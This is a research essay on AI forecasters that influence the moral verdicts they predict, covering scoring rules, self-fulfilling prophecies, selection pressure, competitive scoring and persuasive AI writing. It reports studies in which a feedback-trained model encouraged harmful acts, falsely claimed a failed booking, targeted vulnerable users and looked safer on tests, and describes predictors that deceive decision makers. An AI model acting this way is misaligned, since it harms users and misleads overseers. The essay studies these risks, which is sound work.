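Another remedy is a different proper scoring rule. For questions with two answers, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as one likes, if the curve's steepness has a known limit. These rules penalize mistakes exponentially more as the forecast rises. One would keep the AI within half a point of the truth for any slope up to 0.2. But under that rule, overstating approval by one point is penalized about 3,000 times as heavily when 60% approve as when 40% do. An AI trained on it would have little reason to learn about unpopular treatments. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

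The rule would also end the AI's indifference in Case B by leading it to announce about 81%. The mirror-image rule, which penalizes mistakes most at low approval, would lead it to announce about 19%. An engineer who chose between the two rules for technical convenience would therefore settle the country's verdict on mourning. If the poll also allowed "it depends" as an answer, this remedy would fail, because no proper scoring rule can guarantee near-perfect accuracy with three or more outcomes.

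### Seeking a better score and drifting into one

These calculations show which forecast scores best, but a real system may never search for it. In Case A, a forecaster that learns by repeated correction treats each observed verdict as unaffected by its forecast and settles at the honest 62.5%, while a system that tries different forecasts and keeps whichever scores best settles at 66.7%.

Oesterheld and colleagues think repeated correction may be safer, because its forecasts are honest and the system does not choose among them to serve a goal. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) likewise calls stability under retraining "a meaningful target", including for language models that help generate their own training data. Stability seems a less attractive target for moral forecasts, because in Case B a system that never seeks influence still drifts from the baseline to 20%.

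A 2019 online debate about how such drift might begin started with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Abram Demski's story about an all-purpose prediction machine that might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that the machine would not do so by default. A stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued may notice that publishing this opinion would lower the price, and may then take the extra step of looking for a column that will still be true after investors read it. Maxwell argued that an ordinary machine-learning system looks for patterns in data, treats data about itself like any other data, and can't take its own answer into account because it hasn't produced the answer yet. He offered $100 to anyone who could explain clearly what might go wrong.

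Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments that the argument depends on how the machine learns. If it trains on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its predictions can't affect the outcomes used to score it. If it makes predictions about the real world and trains on what happens next, training will favour versions that find self-fulfilling answers. Engineers might think they were still doing ordinary supervised learning when they had moved closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring reward.

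Demski described a drift that requires no such search. If someone often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it, their behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine learns the more regular pattern, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. Demski called this an optimization by the machine and the person together, though neither is trying to make predictions come true.

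In a mathematical example by Vanessa Kosoy, a machine predicts either A or B on each round. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine assumes that each outcome has a fixed probability, estimates that probability from past rounds, and predicts each outcome with the estimated frequency. If it has predicted B half the time, B will have happened about 50.5% of the time, so it starts to predict B slightly more often. Eventually it always predicts B. It reaches the more reliable prediction without comparing the two, and without any model of how its predictions affect outcomes. If A and B were public acceptance and public rejection of new treatments, a difference of one percentage point in how often people follow the two forecasts would eventually make every verdict a rejection.

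John_Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, who imagined that the machine believes, as a crude rule of thumb, that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The box is in fact the machine itself. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The machine reasons that the owner's precautions depend on the box's prediction, and that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because people who distrust digital storage buy paper and paperclips. That figure would come true if given, so the machine gives it as the correct answer, and its false belief about the box becomes true. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell added that two machines with no knowledge of themselves could drift in the same way if each received the other's predictions. That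 could easily happen to competing companies that forecast the same verdicts.

### When selection exposes the incentive

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways in which a predictor could come to seek influence even if nobody trains it to:

- it might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score
- people or markets might select the predictors that do best
- a predictor trained on historical data might apply what it learned in a setting where it can influence events
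- developers might build it by some method other than the usual gradual adjustment of a network

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of selection. They call an incentive hidden if a learning system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. In one test, a system had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying on the next round and became easy to predict. Systems that learned by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to exploit this.

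The researchers then added selection without changing the score. They trained many systems side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the systems often began to predict above 0.5, which made them less accurate in one round but made the task easier in the next.

In a second test, a system played a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and increased its reward in the next round by a full point. Because the training counted only the immediate reward, the researchers expected the system to defect. Selection again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs without any selection. The Q-learning system usually repeated its last action,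 so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for cooperating the round before, and it credited that reward to its current action.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them and stayed if they liked it. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%. If moral forecasters behave similarly, tests on weak ones could miss a problem that appears in strong ones. A company that runs twenty forecasters and keeps the best performers would be applying this kind of selection, which LawZero's ban on feedback from consequences rules out.

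Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the systems through separate copies of the environment, so that each one inherited the effects of another's behaviour. This worked well in the two simple tests, though a few small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time, and it failed for the recommenders. It would not help in Case A either, because rotation prevents a system from benefiting later from changes it makes now. An AI that announces 66.7% benefits immediately, because its forecast moves the verdict it is scored against.

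### Do predictors make people more predictable?

In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann argues that companies that can steer people will tend to make them easier to predict, because predictability is profitable. An AI assistant might predict its owner more accurately by narrowing the owner's tastes until the owner always wants a burger and fries. Ammann expects human values to become simpler, more uniform or more polarized as a result.

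Carroll objects that predictability need not be the goal. A system rewarded for engagement might do best by making people's values change constantly within a range that brings high rewards. He adds that most current recommenders only pick the item a user is most likely to click on now, and that clickbait can leave users less predictable later. He accepts that recommenders make tastes more alike, but calls this mostly an accidental side effect. He worries most about systems that optimize over many steps, because these can learn to change a person now to get rewards later.

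Ammann largely agrees in reply and says the pressure toward predictability comes from prediction combined with the economic setting in which companies use it. Whether an influence counts as accidental also depends on what one considers the optimizer. A recommender may contain no plan to change its users, while the company that keeps adjusting it in response to profits behaves as if it had one.

The arithmetic supports Ammann when an AI is scored on how accurately it forecasts individual verdicts. The disagreement term rewards uniformity within a single step. Carroll is right that other rewards can push in other directions, which matters more once an AI is rewarded for users' approval.

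His point about many steps also turns out to be important for accuracy. Suppose the AI publishes a forecast every year, and each year's approval depends partly on the previous year's:

approval this year = 0.1875 + 0.2 × forecast + 0.5 × approval last year

If the AI always announces the honest figure, both forecast and approval settle at 62.5%. If it chooses each forecast for the best score that year, it ends up announcing about 69%, and 65% approve. If it instead chooses the single figure that would score best when announced every year, it announces 87.5%, and 72.5% approve. This last approach shifts approval by 10 points, compared with 2.5 when the AI optimizes one year at a time, because it accounts for influence that builds up over time.

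### Making two predictors compete

Conditional forecasts were supposed to let people choose an action without the forecaster's influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes how a single predictor can undermine them. A hospital's intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor gives one unconditional figure, it scores best by answering exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent the extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

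Asking for separate predictions with and without extra care does not solve the problem. The predictor can truthfully report a 90% risk of death without the care and falsely report a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, 90% of patients die, and nobody tests the false prediction. The predictor's expected Brier score is 0.09, where lower is better. If it reported both risks honestly, the hospital would give the care and more patients would live, but the predictor's expected score would be 0.16.

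Hudson's solution is to have at least two predictors and to score each on how much better it does than the others. With two predictors and the Brier score, predictor 1 receives

(p₂ − o)² − (p₁ − o)²

A predictor's score is the other predictor's penalty minus its own, so higher is better. The average score is (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)². The disagreement term q(1 − q) cancels because both predictors face the same outcome, so neither gains an advantage from making that outcome more predictable.

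The decision maker also needs a rule for handling conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it judges each action by the most favourable forecast for that action, then takes the action with the best forecast. Under this rule, the theorem is that if there are at least two predictors and all of them know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every predictor is honest about that action. In an equilibrium, no predictor could improve its score by changing only its own forecasts.

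The earlier example makes the proof easy to follow. In it, 65% would approve of the grief treatment if hospitals offered it widely, and 30% would approve if it stayed in a small trial. Suppose the hospitals want whichever option wins more approval.

1. If both predictors are honest, the hospitals offer the treatment widely and each predictor scores zero.
2. Suppose both say that only 25% would approve of wide use, so that the hospitals keep the trial. Either predictor could switch to 65%. The hospitals would believe the more favourable figure and offer the treatment widely, and the honest predictor would gain 0.16 at the other's expense. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium.
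3. Suppose one predictor says that 80% would approve of the trial. The hospitals keep the trial and 30% approve. The other predictor gains 0.25 by having said 30%, so exaggeration doesn't pay either.

The predictors have less reason to be honest about the option the hospitals reject. They gain nothing by lying about it, but small lies aren't penalized. If the hospitals are willing to choose at random among several acceptable options, they can give the predictors a reason to be honest about each of them. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive rules of this kind can achieve the result. Honest conditional forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The method can handle many options because the decision maker can keep halving the list, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

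### The toy experiment and the assumption of equal knowledge

Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson deliberately gave the predictor an incentive to influence the decision, by letting the training take account of how each forecast would affect it.

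A model trained alone became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because it steered the decision toward predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's satisfaction stopped improving early. Models trained with competitive scoring kept improving on both measures. In one version of Hudson's competition, a model competed with an exact copy of itself. In the other, it made two slightly different predictions by switching off random parts of its network, and these competed with each other.

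In a second experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different predictions eliminated this behavior faster and more completely than removing the incentive to steer did. This is encouraging for a developer who discovers the problem late, though the test environment was tiny and no people reacted to the predictions.

The theorem makes a strong assumption that all predictors know the truth. Suppose predictor 1 knows that 65% would approve of wide use and 30% of the trial, while predictor 2 believes the figures are 55% and 60%. If both report what they believe, the hospitals choose wide use, and predictor 1 gains only 0.01 because predictor 2 was off by ten points. If predictor 1 instead says that 50% would approve of wide use, the highest forecasts the hospitals see are 55% for wide use and 60% for the trial, so they keep the trial. Predictor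 2 is then off by 30 points, and predictor 1 gains 0.09. A better-informed predictor can therefore gain by hiding which option is best and getting the hospitals to choose the one its rival misjudges most.

Hudson acknowledges that the theory needs extending to predictors with different information. In the toy experiment, differences between the two predictions did not lead to dishonesty, but both predictions came from the same model. Using two copies of one model would keep their knowledge similar, but they would also have the same blind spots about grief.

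Competition also removes only the influence that passes through the decision maker's choice. Suppose two AIs each publish a forecast of the verdict itself, and the public reacts to the average. In Case A, neither AI can gain by departing from 62.5%. In Case B, suppose both announce 20%. If one of them switches to 100%, the average becomes 60% and 75% of people approve. The AI that switched is wrong by 25 points and its rival by 55, so the AI that switched wins. When a population is this easily swayed, competing forecasters have a reason to try to change what it believes.

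### What trained language models do

Developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding them with proper scoring rules. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five such rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). In theory, all five reward honesty equally, but they produced somewhat different forecasters. For example, the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on a logarithmic score was better calibrated. The real events in the training had already happened, so no forecast could change them. The study therefore provides no evidence about forecasts that influence outcomes, but it suggests that a trained model may not give exactly the forecast that a formula identifies as best-scoring.

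*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses a different way to exploit a score. If many questions depend on the same election, a forecaster can answer all of them as if one party were certain to win. This worsens its average score but improves its chance of finishing first in a ranking. Researchers have found that human forecasting contests reward similar tactics. It is unclear whether language models use them, partly because the models' answers are not very consistent with one another.

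No published experiment seems to have tested whether a trained language model will shift a forecast to influence the outcome and improve its score. The evidence that systems can exploit such incentives comes from small simulations like those of Krueger and Hudson, which were designed to include the incentive.

Case A would make a simple test. Researchers could have a language model forecast verdicts in a simulated population with Case A's reaction curve, reward it according to individual verdicts, and see where its forecasts settle. A model that only corrects its errors should end up near 62.5%, and one that exploits its influence near 66.7%. Reinforcement learning could find the higher figure by trial and error, but slowly, because the gain is only about 0.001. To detect a difference that small with 80% power at the 5% level, researchers would need verdicts from about 290,000 people after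 each of the two forecasts. A model that could work out the reaction curve and do the algebra could find the higher figure without trial and error. To test for this, researchers could describe the curve to a model trained only on past events and ask it which forecast would earn the best score. They could then ask separately which forecast it would publish.

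## When the AI also creates, words and carries out the options

A forecaster that only answers questions can influence a verdict only through its forecasts. The AI that invented the grief treatment can also recommend it to hospitals, discard other inventions before anyone hears of them, and write the description that adults read before they judge. These actions can influence the verdict even if the public never hears a forecast, so Heitzig's intervals and the other methods that control which forecasts the AI publishes don't prevent this influence.

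### Before and after a policy takes effect

Suppose hospitals introduce the treatment because the AI forecasts 70% approval. Adults then judge something that already exists, and people seem to judge existing arrangements more kindly than ones they expect. Laurin (2018) tested this in three field studies, reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* and described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

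In San Francisco, Laurin asked people about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more favourable to it than those who answered on the Tuesday before. In Ontario, smokers answered two surveys around the start of a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who took the second survey after the ban began said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had reported the first time. Those who took it just before the ban did not change their answers. In the third study, Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more positively in the three days after his inauguration than they had before, even if they had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

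Three days is too short to learn much about a presidency. Laurin's explanation is that people who feel stuck with something look for ways to feel better about it, and the Ontario smokers seem to have adjusted their memories in a way that made the law feel like less of a loss. A widower in a country where most mourners take the pills might similarly come to remember his own year of grief as less important than it was. If people called the pills "acceptable" in a poll after five years, their answers would reflect both this kind of adjustment and what they had learned from watching others recover, and the poll could not separate the two.

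The evidence is uneven. The San Francisco study compared different people on the two dates, and the Ontario study measured memories of smoking instead of opinions about the law. The inauguration study is stronger because it followed the same people and Laurin registered its design and analysis in advance. The size of the change also varies by subject. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, but attitudes moved less after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage. If the effect depends on feeling stuck, it should be weaker for the grief drug, which nobody has to take, than for a ban, except among people whose employers now expect them back at work in three weeks.

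Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed policy overstate the opposition it will meet once it takes effect. An AI that accounts for this can forecast higher approval of a treatment than any current poll shows, and recommend the treatment on that basis. The forecast can then come true because hospitals followed the recommendation.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

If the AI expects people to condemn an option, hospitals never offer it, so nobody learns whether the forecast was correct. The table shows six invented options. Hospitals introduce only those with a forecast above 50%.

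| Option | Forecast | Decision | Approval five years after introduction | Error on the AI's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-week grief treatment | 70% | Introduce | 68% | 2 points |
| Funerals led by an AI | 60% | Introduce | 64% | 4 points |
| Pills against jealousy | 55% | Introduce | 58% | 3 points |
| Chatbot that imitates a dead spouse | 40% | Withhold | Would have been 62% | Not recorded |
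| Drug that blurs memories of a bad marriage | 30% | Withhold | Would have been 55% | Not recorded |
| Hired mourners for people without friends | 20% | Withhold | Would have been 25% | Not recorded |

On its record, the AI has an average error of 3 points and has predicted every majority correctly. Over all six options, its average error is about 10 points, and it was wrong about the majority twice.

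The hidden errors are all underestimates, because hospitals may introduce an option the AI is too optimistic about and discover the error, but may withhold one it is too pessimistic about. Suppose each forecast is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low. An option that 55% would accept then gets a forecast of 65% or 45%. Since hospitals introduce it only when the forecast is 65%, the record for such options contains only overestimates.

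An engineer who trusts that record might lower all forecasts by five points, which would make things worse. An option that 62% would accept used to get a forecast of 52% or 72%, and hospitals introduced it either way. After the change, it would get 47% or 67%, and hospitals would withhold it half the time. Each such correction removes more options that people would have accepted, and the engineer never sees the evidence of the mistake.

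A poll about the withheld options would help only partly. If Laurin is right, people who have never lived with the chatbot will oppose it more than they would after five years with it, so the poll will make the AI's pessimistic forecast look more justified than it was. Whether that matters depends on why approval would have risen to 62%. If people would have found that the chatbot comforted the bereaved, withholding it was a loss, but if they would only have got used to something they couldn't avoid, it is much less clear that anyone has lost anything.

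### An AI that changes the values by which people judge it

When Carroll and colleagues compared people's values with those they would have had without the AI, they did so within a more general model, which extends a standard one for choosing actions. In the standard model, the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. The AI's action can change both:

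T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ and the person in cognitive state θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score badly under the person's original reward function and well under the one they have after the AI has changed them.

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his natural state rates being shown them at −100. They turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more of them at +100. If doing nothing scores zero and each step counts according to Bob's values at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

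−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

An AI that plans one step ahead leaves Bob alone, because converting him would score −100. Over two steps, converting him scores zero, and over three or more it is the best option. Over ten steps it scores 800, although the same ten steps would score −1,000 by Bob's original values. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where there are two possible sets of values and a person can't return from the new set to the old. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

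The same numbers could describe a widow who dreads the grief treatment and is grateful for it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. An AI given only the scores therefore can't distinguish Bob from the widow. It also can't apply Ammann's test of whether people could have steered the change themselves, because the scores leave out that information.

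Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose values count. The middle column below assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the AI looks ten steps ahead unless its rule forbids this.

| Whose values count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: his values at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
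| Final: his values at the end | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Initial: his values at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| Natural shifts: the values he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for better values, and can still change him |
| Constrained: his values at each step, which the AI must not alter | Leaves him alone | Usually permits only doing nothing |
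| Myopic: his current values, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone | Permits influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged: one set of values that someone has declared correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous: every set of values he could come to hold | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

An AI that introduces whatever people will approve of in five years is judging its options by something close to people's final values, which gives it the most freedom to influence those values. Only the verdict of people who have lived with its decisions counts, and the objections of today's adults count only if they last.

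Switching to today's values would avoid this, but it would also commit the AI to current opinion about mourning, even if good arguments against that opinion appeared later. Periodically retraining the AI on new opinions might not help, because people whose values it had helped to preserve would ask for the same things again. An AI that serves someone's present values can also change those values by accident, as with the man whose ambition to write poetry led him into a life he hated.

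Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the unambiguous notion, allows an AI to influence people only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values they could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one for which any alternative that is better by one set of values is worse by another. This would allow a cure for a painful illness that everyone would welcome both before and after receiving it. It would block the grief treatment as long as some people could come to see a short mourning as a betrayal. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

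They also assume that the AI already knows how people's values change, and their examples show that each notion can fail but not how often. But uncertainty about people's values would hardly make the choice easier. A developer must either accept a rule that forbids most actions or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Training on approval

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble the riskier notions in the table. Recommenders that learn from clicks use something like real-time values. Language models that learn from people's ratings of finished answers use something like final values, because people rate each answer after it has affected them.

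In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model is trained to win user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it advise users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it to produce more of the answers that got a thumbs-up and fewer of those that got a thumbs-down.

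Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot began to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. A booking assistant whose booking tool had failed told users it had booked their tickets. In another test, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed the test so that those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. This resembles an AI that recommends the grief treatment because people who have taken it will approve. Williams and colleagues call the test unrealistic for users in general, but think a minority might react this way.

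Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read a hundred random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

The attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge without anyone asking for it, even from a training method that explores only by random variation. Because the users were simulated and the model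 is weak by current standards, we can't infer how often deployed systems behave like this.

### Two descriptions of one drug

An AI can also change the verdict by changing how a treatment is described, without changing the treatment or anyone's experience of it. Suppose that 65% of adults approve when they read about "relief from disabling grief" and 45% approve when they read about "a drug that stops you missing your husband". An AI that forecast 65% can make its forecast correct by using the first description, and one that forecast 45% can do the same with the second.

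Forecasts between the two are just as easy to fulfil. If the AI shows the first description to a share x of the population and the second to everyone else, approval is

0.45 + 0.20x

A forecast of 55% comes true if each description goes to half the country. Choosing a description for each person gives the AI a wider range. Suppose the two totals arise as follows:

| Reaction | Share of adults |
|---|---|
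| Approve under either description | 40% |
| Approve only of "relief from disabling grief" | 25% |
| Approve only of "a drug that stops you missing your husband" | 5% |
| Approve under neither | 30% |

The 5% might be people who distrust euphemisms. An AI that knows who they are can obtain 70% approval, the figure it originally forecast for the treatment, or push approval down to 40%. A company that tested each description on random samples would find only 65% and 45% approval, and would underestimate what the AI could do with personal data.

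Wording and published forecasts also reinforce each other. If a better description raises approval in Case A by 20 points whatever forecast is published, the self-consistent forecast rises by 25 points, from 62.5% to 87.5%, because people react to the higher forecast as well as to the description. In Case B, a description that raises the baseline from 45% to 50% has a much larger effect. Repeatedly correcting the forecast from the new baseline leads to about 87%, instead of the 20% reached from the old one. A small change of wording can therefore decide the verdict in a population that is sensitive to forecasts.

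If the AI gave a separate forecast for each wording, the choice of wording would at least be visible. The AI would report 65% for one description and 45% for the other, and someone else would have to decide which description people should read.

### Experiments with text that an AI wrote

People increasingly read about such questions in an AI's words. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 68,000 public prompts to language models and found that, between 2023 and 2026, people used the models more and more often as authorities on subjective personal questions. Another 140,000 prompts, donated by 52 participants from their own histories, showed a similar trend. Many of these participants had not realized how often they handed judgments and decisions to the models, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis.

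The first experiments on whether an AI's wording changes people's opinions used writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

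*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to other questions, some of them plainly moral. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. In the second experiment, 1,097 people who had given their opinions weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking.

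Opinions moved toward the AI's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes". *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they moved even among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the content of the arguments doesn't explain all of the change. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (Science News) reports that about three quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, made no measurable difference.

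The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing, and had biased the assistant on purpose. But an assistant can be biased without its developer intending it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examined logs from 1,291 writing sessions, notes that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present. It also found that people began to evaluate and elaborate on the AI's suggestions instead of searching their memories for something to say. This may help explain the opinion changes.

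Expertise may not protect people either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 professional analysts a dataset and an AI coding agent, and asked them to recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

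The agent's view of the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin tosses were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. More than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

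These were technical judgments, which people may hold less firmly than views about mourning, and the sample is small. The result is still worrying for moral verdicts, because the agent did not need to say anything false. A rule that every description of the grief treatment must be true would permit both descriptions above. An ethics committee that used such an agent to prepare its review might follow the agent's suggestions about what counts as harm, whom to compare and which outcomes to measure, and its members might still regard the verdict as their own.

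An AI may also write the verdicts themselves. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions. A language model turned each view into a paragraph, which the participants could edit to match their opinion. They changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Many may have found the draft accurate. But if a public consultation on the grief treatment received 10,000 comments written this way, most of the wording would come from a few models, and an AI that read the comments to learn what people think would partly be reading text it had written itself.

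### Fixing the wording and reporting several

The simplest protection against convenient wording is to fix the description before the AI makes its forecast, so that it can't choose between 65% and 45% afterwards. Someone other than the AI should write the description, because the AI may choose the more favourable one at the start. But other writers have views too. A hospital would probably prefer "relief from disabling grief", and a religious charity something closer to the other description.

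Each side could write a description, and everyone could see both. The experiment with the analysts suggests that a single honest case can be very persuasive, but nobody in it heard an equally good case for the other option. Repeating it with two agents arguing opposite sides would show whether the effects cancel out.

Even if the AI has no control over how its options are described, the description could influence which options it invents. If the standard form covers side effects, cost and recovery time, an AI that seeks approval has a reason to design treatments that do well on those items and badly on something the form omits, such as whether patients still want to visit the grave. The people who write the form would need to revise it as new kinds of treatment appear, without letting the AI learn the new questions too early.

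A forecast for one wording also gives little information about how stable the verdict is. The AI could forecast approval under many descriptions and report the lowest and highest figures along with the average. *IssueBench* (2025) uses a similar method to measure whether a model's texts favour one side of political issues. It combines 212 issues, three framings of each and 3,916 templates for writing requests into about 2.5 million prompts. The same approach could generate hundreds of descriptions of the grief treatment. The average would depend on how many favourable descriptions the set contained, so the range would be more informative. If approval stays between 62% and 66% whatever the wording, a hospital can rely on it much more than if it runs from 45% to 65%.

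For the invented population above, the most useful figures would be that 40% approve under both descriptions and 70% under at least one. Researchers can't get these figures by showing each description to a separate sample. They would have to show both to the same people, and half should see them in the opposite order, since the first description might affect how people react to the second.

The writing experiments also suggest an easier precaution. Mor Naaman, who led the work on biased assistants, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Researchers could similarly ask survey respondents what they think of shorter mourning before showing them any AI-written text, and then measure how much the text changed their answers. The change would show how much of the verdict depends on the description, but it wouldn't make the second answer wrong, since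 people may have learned something from the text.

### Trials and lotteries

Unlike these precautions, a small trial would deal with the options that hospitals withhold. Twenty towns could try the chatbot that imitates a dead spouse, and stop if the trial went badly. The results would provide the first evidence for testing the AI's forecast of 40%.

Stopping the trial would not necessarily undo its effects. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, a town can quickly reverse the change to the state of the world by withdrawing the chatbot, but it may not be able to reverse changes to people's cognitive state, such as their new views on talking to the dead.

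A trial is also less informative because it can be reversed. If people come to accept things partly because they feel stuck with them, they are likely to accept a temporary trial less readily than a permanent service. Approval in a town might be 50% during a trial and 60% once the service was permanent. This is a reason not to treat the trial as a prediction of national opinion, but perhaps not a reason to distrust its verdict, since less of the approval would come from resignation.

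If the towns that volunteer already like the idea, their approval will be higher than elsewhere, and the AI's forecast may look too pessimistic even though it was right about the country as a whole. Choosing at random among willing towns would allow a fair comparison within that group, but not with towns that refused.

Someone must also choose which withheld options to try. If the AI chooses, it can pick those whose low forecasts are most likely to prove right. Choosing at random prevents this. Suppose hospitals withhold 200 options a year and try ten of them, chosen at random regardless of the AI's forecasts. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average error in the ten trials will have a standard error of about five points. That is precise enough to detect an average underestimate of 17 points, as found for the three withheld options in the table.

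The lottery has the same purpose as the erasures that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, but erasing an answer shows what people think when they haven't read the forecast, whereas deciding by lottery shows what they think of options that the AI would have kept from them. If the lottery covered popular options too, hospitals would sometimes withhold a treatment with a forecast of 70% and sometimes offer one with a forecast of 30%, which would supply evidence for conditional forecasts. A lottery could also assign the wording, so that the treatments the AI favoured didn't always come with the description it would choose.

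A lottery is harder to justify ethically than erasing an answer, because it would deliberately expose people to things that an apparently accurate forecaster expects most of them to condemn. Just as nobody should randomize a treatment that might kill patients, a review board would have to exclude dangerous options first, and the AI's errors about those options would remain unknown. The board could limit this loss of information by excluding only physically dangerous options. If it also excluded options its members found distasteful, their own predictions of public condemnation would replace the AI's.

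The lottery also covers only the options the AI discloses. If the AI invents a thousand treatments and discards all but ten before anyone sees a list, the record will be incomplete no matter how carefully hospitals randomize the ten. Developers would need to log the discarded treatments and include some in the lottery.

### What OpenAI's rules say about influence

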